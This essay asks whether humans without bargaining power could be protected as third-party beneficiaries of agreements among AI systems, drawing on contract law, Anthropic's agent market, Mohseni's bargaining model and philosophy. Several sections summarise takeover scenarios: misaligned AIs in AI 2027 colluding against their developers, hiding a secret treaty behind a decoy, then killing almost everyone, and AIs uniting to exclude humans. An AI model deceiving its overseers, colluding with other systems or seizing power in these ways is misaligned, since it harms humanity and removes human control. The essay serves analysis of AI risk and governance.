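# Humans as Third-Party Beneficiaries of Agreements Among AI Systems

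## Agreements among AI systems and the place of humans in them

A third-party beneficiary is someone who is not a party to an agreement but whom the parties intend to benefit. Life insurance is the usual example. A husband signs a contract with an insurer, which pays his widow when he dies. Contract lawyers have long argued over what such a beneficiary can demand. International lawyers have met the same problem in treaties by which states promise each other to treat certain people well.

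The problem could also arise for humanity as a whole. Suppose that several AI systems become powerful enough to run their own affairs, want different things, and would rather negotiate than fight. Suppose also that humans have nothing these systems need and no way to hurt them. Humans would then have no part in the negotiation, but the agreement might still protect them, for example by reserving Earth for them or forbidding the systems to kill them. How far humans could rely on such a promise depends on who can enforce it, who decides what it means and who can cancel it.

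### Party, beneficiary and object

Two brothers, Adam and Bruno, inherit a house and some savings. Clara, their parents' old housekeeper, lives in the house without a lease. Adam takes the house and Bruno takes the savings. Bruno is fond of Clara, so he has Adam promise him that she can stay for life. Adam and Bruno are the *parties*, whose consent creates the agreement and is required to change it. Adam, who makes the promise, is the *promisor*, and Bruno, who receives it, is the *promisee*. Clara is the *beneficiary*. She loses her home if Adam breaks his promise, although nobody has promised her anything.

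The case is different if Adam wants the house empty, Bruno doesn't mind, and they agree that Bruno will move Clara to a flat he owns in another town. Even if every page of this agreement mentions Clara, she is only its *object*, a person or thing that the parties dispose of without intending to benefit it. The flat may turn out nicer than her old room, but that would be luck, and the brothers would break no promise if they found it convenient to move her again next year.

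In another version of the example, Clara owns the strip of land with the only road to the house. The brothers need the road, so she negotiates with them and grants a right of way in return for her room for life. She is now a party to the agreement because she has *bargaining power*, the ability to obtain terms by withholding something others need or by imposing burdens on them.

In the version where Clara is only a beneficiary, Adam might change the locks. Someone would then have to *invoke* the agreement, which means bringing the breach before a person or body that must act on it. Bruno may have moved abroad and lost interest, so it matters whether Clara can do this herself. If her grandson moves in to nurse her and Adam objects that the promise covered only Clara, someone has to *interpret* the agreement, which means making a decision that binds both brothers about what it means and whom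 it covers. If the brothers want to sell ten years later, it matters whether they can *amend* the agreement, by changing or ending the promise, without asking her. If the brothers alone hold all three powers, Clara has to depend on Adam's conscience and Bruno's affection. She is better protected if she, or someone she can count on, holds even one of the powers.

An agreement among AI systems could contain an equivalent of Clara's room, a *protective clause* that reserves resources, territory or safety for humans. But the comparison is weak on enforcement. A judge can order Adam to hand over the new key, whereas AI systems strong enough to divide the world between them would have no court above them unless they created one.

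### Deals that AI agents make for people

Today's AI systems operate under human courts and already bargain with each other. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran among employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each volunteer then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel. Once trading began, no human stepped in or approved a deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

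In American law, the parties to such agreements are the people who deploy the AI systems. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the "electronic agents of the parties" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did. This wording distinguishes the software from the parties it acts for. The provision comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and forty-nine states have adopted it. The law professor Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, describes it as a rule of attribution, under which an agent's actions count as those of whoever deployed it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in February 2024, when it held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had promised a customer against the airline's policy. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for itself.

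The word "agent" can mislead here. In the law of agency an agent is a person who consents to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control, and who is liable for going beyond the authority given. Software gives no such consent, and, as Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out, it faces no financial or criminal penalty either. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and they insist that AI agents remain software. (Agency lawyers also use "third party" for the outsider with whom an agent does business. That outsider usually becomes a party to the contract and is something quite different from a third-party beneficiary.)

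Legal frameworks already address who the parties are when AI models transact for people, so on that question Anthropic's researchers went too far in writing that such frameworks "simply don't exist yet". In addition to the American statutes, the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law for national legislators in July 2024. The commission wrote it for computer systems that act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person" (UNCITRAL, 2024), and it extends to machine-to-machine transactions (UN Information Service, 2024).

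Many other questions are open, including whether a company's staff can approve a clause they have never read by carrying out the contract. Hoffman imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff, unaware of the clause, take delivery and pay the invoices as usual. Standard answers to such questions are still being drafted. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was in its seventh draft in May 2026, and the European Law Institute had not yet approved it.

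Scholars disagree more fundamentally about whether two language models can make a contract at all. American students learn that a contract depends on outward signs of agreement, not private thoughts. James Toomey, whose article Hoffman discusses, imagines one model offering a thousand widgets for $1,000 and another accepting, with all the outward signs present. Toomey thinks it absurd to enforce the result, because the models mean nothing by their words and because the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as autonomy and reliance, refer to the minds of persons. Hoffman largely agrees when no one has connected the two models to anything. But he replies that actual disputes will involve people at both ends, such as a supplier who has already shipped the widgets, and that deployers would abuse the excuse "my agent did it, not me" if they could use it. Hoffman's argument seems stronger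 for commercial cases. Neither writer supposes that the software has a claim of its own, and both look for a human whose agreement it was.

People can get poor terms even when they are parties to an agreement. Anthropic also ran simulated versions of its market in which each participant had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average, and one broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with perfect fairness in the middle. This was a small pilot with volunteers from a single company, so the exact figures matter little, but it suggests that people may be unable to judge how well an AI system has bargained for them. Riedl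 and Desai describe another danger, in which an agent finds a product at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with the more expensive seller. Still, the contract in these cases is the user's own, and the user can switch agents, complain, or go to court in their own name.

One trade in the Anthropic market reversed the usual roles, with a human as the party and an AI system as the nearest thing to a beneficiary. An employee had told her agent that it could buy something for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, which the office now keeps on Claude's behalf.

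In a 2019 article about artificial general intelligence (AGI), John Linarelli asked whether an AI system could be a party to a contract in its own right. By AGI he means an AI with a cognitive architecture of its own. Such a contract, he wrote, would have at least one party that was neither a human nor a recognised legal person such as a corporation. He would allow an AGI to be a party only once its cognition resembled a human's, because he holds that contract law exists to serve human needs. Nancy Kim, in her 2021 review of the article for the online journal Jotwell, remarks that one could say the law took this risk long ago, when it let corporations make contracts. Linarelli's proposal assumes that humans decide whether AI systems may take part, but in a settlement among autonomous AI systems, the systems would decide who could take part.

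### Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

A settlement of that kind would divide resources and limit conflict, with no employer or customer behind it. Nothing like it exists. The most detailed descriptions are in fiction, above all *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that millions of people have read, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a race to build superhuman AI, and has two endings.

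In the "race" ending, both countries' AI systems are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their developers intended. The American system, Agent-5, and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, want different things, but during 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. By 2029 both countries have built enormous arsenals of drones, and the AIs propose a peace. Each country is to retire its own system and run a common successor, Consensus-1, which the two AIs will design together and which will officially desire the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. The governments accept and, under international monitoring, replace the chips that ran the old systems.

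The narrator of *AI 2027* calls this a sham. The AIs did compromise, but with each other, to avoid having to fight, and a footnote explains that Consensus-1 serves the interests of its two parent systems. For some months people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and most of them conclude that AI alignment has been solved. Meanwhile, Consensus-1 is waiting until it can be sure of winning. In mid-2030, when its factories have filled the space around the cities and humans have become an obstacle, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies.

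On paper, the agreement was between two human governments, with all of humanity as the beneficiary. The agreement that took effect in practice was between the AIs. It had no clause protecting humans, who were at most something it dealt with. Like Clara's pleasant flat, the good months depended on convenience and were not guaranteed by any promise.

The other ending, "slowdown", also has a Consensus-1, whose overriding task there really is to enforce a treaty. The American system in this version, Safer-4, is loyal to its developers. DeepCent-2 is disloyal to its own and makes Safer-4 an offer without telling China's leaders. The two systems agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources of space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and they draft a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while Beijing hears only about the decoy. For a few extra percent of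 the resources, DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese state. China's leaders are plainly the object of that bargain, whereas the Americans were represented in it by a system that works for them.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a similar story with three systems. Two misaligned ones take 50% and 25% of space, and a third, Elara-3, holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 again enforces a public treaty and a secret division of resources, but this time it honors both, so humanity survives but loses three quarters of its possible future. Here too, some humans have a loyal AI among the negotiators. None of these stories contains the pure case of the third-party beneficiary, in which the systems promise to protect humans even though no negotiator works for them.

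All three are fiction written as forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also call the story one of many possible futures, and in November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later. The scenario is good evidence that informed people find such a settlement conceivable, but poor evidence of how likely one is. Its central device, a successor bound to obey a treaty, is also hypothetical. They say this is impossible today but would become easy once people can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose. If so, the designers could also bind the successor to a protective clause, if they wanted to.

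### The supposition that humans have no bargaining power

Humans would most need a third-party beneficiary clause if they had no bargaining power. With some power, they could ask to become a party to the agreement, as Clara did when she owned the road. *AI 2027* describes how they might lose that power. In December 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup but prefers to wait, because humans might still be able to shut it down and still have nuclear weapons. Two years later, a few human businesses still trade with the robot economy, some by collecting old equipment for scrap, but they sell nothing that Consensus-1 needs.

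The supposition is disputed and does not describe the present. Even within the fiction, it holds in only one ending. In the 2026 sequel, the misaligned systems settle because they put their chance of a successful takeover at about 10%, and some humans do comparatively well as a result. Outside fiction, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The US and Chinese governments could therefore decide between them who gets the chips. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan of this type, published in July 2026, which calls for a deal among all major world powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Humans would be the parties to that agreement, which would govern AI systems.

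Powerlessness is also a matter of degree, and people with a little leverage might get a little of what they ask for. People usually obtain promises by offering something the other side wants, which those with no leverage cannot do. If AI systems still wrote a clause to protect them, the reason would have to lie in the systems' own aims or in their dealings with one another.

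## Why AI systems that do not need humans might still promise to protect them

A sceptic would doubt that AI systems would ever make such a promise, and would expect it to be fragile if they did. The argument is short:

1. An agreement contains only terms that at least one party wants.
2. Humans without bargaining power cannot make any party want them protected.
3. So the agreement contains a protective clause only if some party wants one for reasons of its own.
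4. The clause lasts only as long as those reasons last.

In the story of the two brothers, Clara got her room because Bruno was fond of her. If he had been indifferent, the contract would not have included her, and if his fondness fades, Adam can persuade him to drop the promise.

An agreement generally contains only rules that some party wants, but a party can want a rule without wanting everything that follows from it. For example, two AI systems might agree not to take anything that already has an owner, because each worries about its own factories. If they word the rule that broadly, it also protects a Kenyan farmer's claim to her farm, even though neither system considered her.

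In this scenario, humans cannot influence the AI systems once the negotiation starts, but they can earlier, while they still train the systems and can shut them down. That training may shape what a system wants in the negotiation. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, therefore recommends that, while humans can still halt AI development, they build devices that commit AI to future terms. A device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Whenever it is built, the device would eventually have to bind a system that might be able to outthink whatever enforces it.

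The last step of the sceptic's argument is the weakest, because a clause can outlive the reasons for it. This can happen if ending the clause requires the consent of a party that still wants it, or if the parties fear reopening the whole settlement. How long the clause lasts depends partly on the rules for amending it and partly on why the parties wrote it.

### Leverage and care in Mohseni's model

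Mohseni models humans and a single AI bargaining over one unit of resources, and asks when humans end up better off than before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks broke down. For humans, that may be less than they had before AI, since the AI could take land and energy from them. Both sides can therefore accept a peaceful bargain that leaves humans poorer than if they had never built the AI.

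| Symbol | Meaning | Value if humans have no bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| xₕ | Share of resources that gives humans their pre-AI welfare | Small, but above 0 |
| κ | Capability: what the AI achieves for its own goal per unit of resources | High |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without human help | 1 |
| γ | Loss humans can inflict on the AI if talks fail, as a fraction of its greatest possible output | 0 |
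| δ | Loss to humans if talks fail, as a fraction of their pre-AI welfare | Above 0 if the AI wants what they have |
| p | The AI's other bargaining advantages, such as patience and speed | Near 1 |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare | Open |

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, which gives a baseline b of 0.632. If AI technology makes resources a hundred times as productive, humans need a share of only 0.01 to reach the same welfare.

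Suppose that the AI does not care about humans at all. If it agrees to leave them a share x, its output is κ(1 − x). If talks fail, its output is κ(θ − γ), which is what it can make alone minus the damage humans do. It agrees only if agreement leaves it with more. Capability cancels out of the comparison, and the most the AI will concede is (1 − θ) + γ. Humans can therefore keep their former welfare only if

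xₕ < (1 − θ) + γ

For an AI to prefer protecting humans, the share of resources they need must be smaller than its dependence on them plus the loss they can impose on it. An AI that could do 90% of its work without humans would concede up to 10% of resources, ten times the 1% they need in this example. A fully independent AI would concede only as much as humans could make it lose. If they could destroy 5 units of its output, an AI with a capability of 100 would lose 5%, so it would rather give up the 1%. At a capability of 10,000, the same damage is only 0.05%, so the AI would rather take the loss.

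For humans without bargaining power, θ is 1 and γ is 0, so an AI that does not care about them concedes nothing. Competition between AI systems does not help these humans, because rivals may bid against each other for human help but will not bid more than it is worth, which in this case is nothing.

The AI then has to care about humans, which in the model means only that it acts as if their welfare counted. It gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. Leaving humans the share they need costs it κxₕ of output and produces human welfare of b. The trade is worthwhile for the AI only if αb exceeds (1 − α)κxₕ, which gives a lower bound on alignment:

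α ≥ κxₕ / (κxₕ + b)

With a needed share of 0.01, the bound is 1/1.632, or about 0.61, at a capability of 100, and 100/100.632, or about 0.994, at a capability of 10,000. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the exact requirements are higher, at 0.73 and 0.996, because the last part of the human share adds less to welfare than the first. These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so 0.61 means little by itself. In any fixed units, though, both the bound and the exact requirement rise towards 1, which is perfect alignment, as capability grows.

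### Several AI systems and one bill

In Mohseni's main model, humans bargain with AI, but they would not take part in a settlement among AI systems. What humans would get if talks failed and the AI's bargaining advantages over them would then no longer matter. The bound on alignment would still apply, because it depends only on how much an AI gives up to provide the human share and how much that AI values human welfare.

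A system that doesn't care about humans will agree to set aside 1% for them if a system that does care makes up its loss. The caring system then bears the whole loss, so it must value human welfare enough to meet the bound. It may be strong enough to get the 1% without compensating the other system. But it could then have demanded the 1% for itself, so it will ask for a human reserve instead only if it values human welfare that highly.

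A result in Mohseni's appendix comes closer to the case of a third-party beneficiary. Several AIs each decide how much to give to humans, who only receive. Human welfare is then a public good. It benefits everyone who values it, no matter who gives, so each AI that cares about humans would prefer that another AI give. Mohseni proves that an AI gives only if every AI that cares more about humans has already given all it has.

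In the example with a capability of 100, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 wants humans to have about 2.2% of resources. An AI with an alignment of 0.5 wants them to have none, so it keeps everything and grows faster. One well-aligned AI is therefore not enough to maintain the 2.2% share. If each AI's growth depends on the resources it keeps, the human share eventually drops to 1% or below, however small the less aligned AI was at the start.

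The proof assumes that each AI decides alone what to give, and an agreement could change that. People who would not each pay for a lighthouse may all vote for a tax to build one. If a protective clause obliges every system to give up the same fraction of its resources, no system can outgrow the others by giving less. Systems that care about humans therefore have a reason to write protection into the agreement instead of relying on voluntary giving. They would still have to offer the systems that don't care something in return for their consent, while they have enough resources to do so.

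They would also have to catch cheats, meaning variants that leave humans nothing. In another of Mohseni's results, cheats spread unless the expected penalty is at least the share of resources that aligned variants give up. If that share is 1%, even weak enforcement is enough. Monitors who catch one cheat in ten and confiscate a fifth of its resources impose an expected penalty of 2%. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a smaller fraction of cheats as cheats multiply. With these numbers, aligned variants win only while cheats hold less than half of the resources.

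If a clause protects humans because some AI systems care about them, it lasts only as long as those systems keep caring and have enough power to uphold it. It can last a long time if many systems care about humans and bind the others to the clause early.

### Whether humans are cheap to leave alone

AI systems would need to care much less about humans to protect them if they had little use for what humans own. Barnett (2024) proposed giving AI systems legal rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Discussing a later period when human labour hardly matters, he wrote in the comments that harming humans would become easier for AIs as humans lost influence, but "it would simultaneously become less important to do so". Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason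 to oppose them.

One objection is that AIs might treat humans as people treat wild animals, which they kill without hostility when they clear a forest. Barnett expects humans to do better because they can negotiate and organise, and because they may enhance their own minds to keep up. He adds that AIs may want norms that protect less capable agents, since any of them could one day be less capable than the others. The ability to negotiate seems of little use to people with nothing to offer. Enhancement might restore humans' bargaining power, but the question here is why AIs would protect humans who have none. The point about norms does apply to powerless humans, and it resembles an older argument about law.

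Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, argued that if AIs don't care about humans, they would all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property. Barnett had relied on the standard finding that rational opponents can usually find a settlement both prefer to fighting. Byrnes answered that the settlement depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. The less AIs would lose in a war against humans, he said, the worse the terms for humans, until AIs offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that humans could still expect a comfortable retirement, though he admitted that he had not fully defended this. Mohseni's model counts against this reply, because growth alone gives AIs that don't care about humans no reason to share.

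Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI can get all it wants without touching anything humans have, humans lose nothing when there is no agreement. They disagree about how likely this is. An AI could harm humans without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

Much depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it, without limit, relative to what humans would get from that unit. One argument for this premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. If the premise is false, near-perfect alignment is no longer needed. For example, if the value of resources to the AI stays where it was at a capability of 1, the bound is 0.01/0.642, or about 0.016, at every level of capability, and an AI with a slight concern for humans might leave them enough.

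Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42% of them required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the AI's appetite grew with its capability, compared with none when it did not. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the premise that appetite grows with capability.

The bound also stops rising if human needs shrink as fast as AI capability grows. In the example, a capability of 10,000 requires an alignment of only 0.61 if resources in human hands become 10,000 times as productive. Mohseni doubts that this can continue, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. If people also want to be able to correct the AI, some alignment is necessary even when its goals are modest, because such an AI still has a reason to resist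 correction. A clause that reserved land and sunlight for humans would not give them the ability to correct the AI.

A system that has no reason to harm humans gives up little by promising not to, but it has no particular reason to make the promise either, just as Adam might leave Clara alone for years without signing anything. Because the promise requires so little of the system, a party that wants a protective clause can obtain one easily. Humans are still exposed if the systems' needs change, for instance if a new technology suddenly makes the land under human cities valuable.

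### What AI systems fear from one another

Two AI systems with no interest in humans might still care which of them gets what humans own. If one seized Earth's mines, power stations and chip factories, it could become strong enough to threaten the other. They might therefore agree to leave these assets alone, and people would be safe much as villagers are in a demilitarised zone. This protection is weak because the systems could remove the same fear by splitting the assets between them, and they would lose interest in the assets once their own industry was far larger. The agreement would also cover the assets but not the people, whom the systems could remove without changing the balance of power.

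AI systems might uphold a general rule of property, which would also protect humans, because they fear conflict among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares a world of vastly superior robots to a country in which one might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they look for a country whose people obey the law and will leave their property alone, without surveying those people's values. Hanson argues that humans could live comfortably on what they own if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves".

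Hanson explained a day later, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, why the strong would keep to such a law. The rest of society could rob all retirees today, but it doesn't. The robbery would be difficult to organise, and once people had done it, robbing another small group would be easier, so everyone would have to fear being next. Intended victims with many ties to the rest of society would also hear of the plan early and could suggest someone else to rob.

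On this account, humans are safe because AI systems need the same rule to protect their own property. This could be the most durable reason for protecting humans, since it doesn't depend on affection and the systems would put their own property at risk by abolishing the rule.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* tests Hanson's claim by asking which supports of law would survive in a world of machines. Two of them do not depend on human nature. Conspirators have trouble recruiting a majority without being exposed, and many potential recruits think they might be the next victims. Compassion and conformity also help keep human societies stable, but AI systems might have neither. Hated minorities are a useful test because few people feel compassion for them. The essay tentatively concludes that these minorities suffer badly, but usually less than they would without law.

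The protection also depends on how many powerful systems there are. Three agents with as much power as everyone else combined can organise a takeover more easily than millions of agents can. The settlements in *AI 2027* and its sequel involve two or three systems, which is about the worst case for Hanson's argument. With only two, there are no other systems to fear being robbed next, and the two need only agree with each other to rob humans.

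A clear dividing line between humans and AI systems is also dangerous, because if AI systems rob humans, each system can treat the robbery as a special case that has no bearing on its own safety. The essay therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship among them, and warns against separate laws for separate groups. This is a problem for a protective clause that names humans, because it draws such a line, and the AI systems could delete the clause without weakening any rule that protects the systems themselves. A general rule that never mentions humans may protect them better, as long as they count as owners under it.

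Barnett's point about norms also applies, since an AI that expects to fall behind newer models has a reason to keep the rule protecting weak owners. Byrnes replied that the word "norm" is misleading when applied to agents who don't want to conform. In Byrnes's view, nearly all humans care about doing what the people around them respect, and will punish offenders even when doing so leaves them worse off. Among agents without that motive, a rule holds only if someone imposes it by force, and the enforcers may join a coalition that gains by breaking it. This weakens Hanson's case but does not refute it, because even selfish agents have a reason to uphold the rule if they fear being the next victim.

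Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer profit as a different reason for AI systems to leave humans in peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under current law, they argue, humans and advanced AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though both would be better off at peace. Many small trades would change this, because over time they would be worth more than anything either side could seize.

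The argument works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans may have something to sell for longer than people expect, since even an AI that is better at everything might have more valuable uses for its time than minor tasks. Mohseni answers that what humans add must also be worth more than the share they need. He quotes Salib and Goldstein's exception for the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

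Salib and Goldstein also expect that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down, and nothing else, would fail, because it would help one side only at the expense of the other and because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved. A promise by AI systems not to harm powerless humans has much the same problems with the roles reversed. But it has one advantage over a direct pact between humans and AIs not to destroy each other. Such a pact is unenforceable, they point out, because a breach would leave nobody able to sue. If one of several AI systems broke a promise about humans, the other systems would still be there to object.

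### Rules that leave the weak out

Hanson's argument works only if the systems' rule covers humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects that it won't. In a discussion of Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, he compared AI systems to the European powers, which were constantly at war with each other yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who advises registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the European balance of power, and writes that this prophet "would have been disastrously wrong".

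Kokotajlo also explains why humans would be the ones to lose out, even though all the AIs but one could ally with humans against the remaining AI. AIs would keep gaining power relative to humans, so each new coalition would have less use for a human ally. A side that didn't have to worry about human casualties could also fight more freely. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

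A sceptic in the discussion replied that AIs would not arrive as a foreign power, since humans build them and each starts out serving particular humans. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. They cannot invade it, so they come to trade and work on the islanders' terms. The islanders may use European technology, but their religion forbids them to understand it. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo thinks it absurd to expect the islanders to still be in charge. He designed the story to give that answer, but it does show a weakness in Hanson's advice, because early integration may not protect a group that can never catch up.

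*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) describes how AI systems might exclude humans from their agreements. It argues against a plan to keep control of several misaligned AIs by playing them off against each other. Other critics had suggested that such AIs would cooperate by reading each other's code, or by reasoning so similarly that each could predict the others. They might even build a common successor with a weighted mixture of their goals, as the two systems in *AI 2027* do. Ruthenis finds this plausible but thinks a simpler argument is enough. In that argument, powerful agents talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to the weak, so they have more chances to adjust the deal in their own favour.

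In the example, two rival industrial nations are drawn to a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe makes one nation a reasonable offer of help against the other in return for protection. But the nations meet with each other far more often than with the tribe. The nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other negotiations, and its rival learns of the scheme and makes a better counter-offer. The two nations then reach a settlement that harms the tribe, although they hate each other more than they dislike the tribe.

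Humans without bargaining power would be in a worse position than the tribe, which at least had local knowledge to trade. But a third-party beneficiary does not need to take part in the negotiation. Its protection depends on whether any of the negotiating parties wants it protected, and Ruthenis assumes from the outset that none of the AIs cares about humans for their own sake. The story explains why weak negotiators get bad terms, but it does not show that a party with its own reasons for a protective clause would drop it.

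A commenter under the post challenged that assumption, arguing that misaligned AIs with random goals would be at odds with each other as well as with humans. AIs that shared some human values would have more in common, and those values would be the natural basis for a coalition. The misaligned AIs might then form an opposing one. The commenter compared this to the Second World War, in which the Allies shared a commitment to democracy, while the Axis powers were allied out of necessity and would probably have fought each other had they won.

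The commenter also disputed the colonial history, saying that the colonisers raced each other and cooperated very little. When Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, the commenter conceded that they generally hadn't, but said that outcomes varied a lot and that the choice of ally seemed to matter. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. If this is right, colonial history is poor evidence that rival powers unite against the weak, though it is still good evidence that the weak can lose badly even when their rivals don't unite.

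A coalition around human interests would give the clause protecting humans wider support than one system's affection could, since members with different goals could all accept it. But AIs that communicate easily do not need an obvious point to agree on, and they could settle on any division that suits the strongest of them. Whether the coalition forms would depend mainly on how many of the systems care about humans and how much those systems control when negotiations begin. Ruthenis and the commenter differ most over what AI systems would want, which humans can influence only while they are still training the systems.

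## Whether a beneficiary has a right or only receives a benefit

If AI systems promise each other to leave humans alone and one of them breaks the promise, it wrongs the other systems. Humans lose something too, but a loss doesn't always violate a right. Suppose Adam promises Bruno that he will let Clara live in his house, then puts her out. Adam has broken his word to Bruno and left Clara with nowhere to live, but philosophers disagree about whether he also owed Clara the room.

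They are arguing about the direction of a duty, meaning whom it is owed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a claim-right, the kind of right at issue here, when another person owes them a duty. A duty can concern something without being owed to it. A gardener has a duty to water the roses, but owes it to the employer. If Clara is in the position of the roses, Bruno can release Adam from his promise without violating any right of hers, and if Adam breaks it, he has to make amends only to Bruno.

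### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his 1751 book on morals, Hume asked what people would owe to beings that could never fight back. He held that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. To support this, he imagined situations in which it would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than enough, nobody would divide things into mine and yours. If everyone loved others as themselves, nobody would ask for a promise, because others would do the favour anyway. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever might save them, whoever owns it, and Hume did not think this a crime.

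Hume then imagined creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist. People would be bound by humanity, in the sense of kindness, to give them "gentle usage", but not by justice, because the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves. The creatures could not own anything against their masters' will, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

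Humans without bargaining power would be in the position of these creatures. Hume's reasoning does not depend on which species is stronger, so if it is sound, powerful AI systems would owe humans kindness at most. Hume also assumed that the strong feel some compassion, which AI systems might not.

Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. Europeans, he wrote, had been tempted to imagine that Native Americans were too, and had dropped all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in their treatment of them. Kindness disappeared along with justice in that case, which is a reason not to rely on gentle usage. Hume's example of women is more hopeful. In many nations men denied women all property, and were strong enough to keep doing so as long as they stood together, but Hume observed that women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. A weak group may therefore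 gain rights if individual members of the strong group are attached to it, much as Hanson's retirees are safer if they have ties to the rest of society.

Hume's theory also covers promises that the strong make to each other about the weak, although he did not discuss them. The masters are roughly equal and need to trust one another, so justice requires them to keep their promises, including a promise to treat the creatures gently. A clause protecting humans would therefore make gentle treatment a duty of justice that the AI systems owe each other, although humans would still have no right to it. This duty would last only while the systems remained roughly equal. If one became so strong that the others could no longer resist it, then by Hume's argument it would no longer owe them justice, and so would no longer be bound by the clause.

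The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects this link between power and justice in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Social contract theories usually imagine people of roughly equal power who agree on principles because each expects to gain. Nussbaum argues that such theories merge the question of who makes the principles with the question of whom they are for. People with severe mental disabilities cannot help write the principles, and neither can animals. If the principles are only for those who write them, both groups are left out or must wait until the writers have settled everything important. Once the two questions are separated, being unable to help write the principles does not rule out having a claim under them. Nussbaum bases claims on dignity and on what a creature needs to live well, not on what it can contribute.

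In a settlement among AI systems, the systems would make the principles, but those principles could still be partly for humans. Nussbaum's distinction between who makes principles and whom they are for removes one reason for denying that powerless humans have claims. It does not give the systems a motive to respect those claims, or settle whether an agreement can create a new claim for someone who took no part in it.

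### Who holds the right that a promise creates

The English legal philosopher Hart gave an example that closely resembles Clara's case in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). In return for a favour, a man promises an elderly woman's son that he will look after her while the son is away. Hart argued that only the son acquires a right. The mother will benefit, and the duty concerns her, but the man owes it to her son.

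The example relies on the will theory, or choice theory, of rights. *Hart on Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that on this view a right gives one person control over another's freedom. The son can insist on the care, forgive a lapse, or release the carer from his promise. The mother can turn the carer away, but she cannot release him from his promise to her son.

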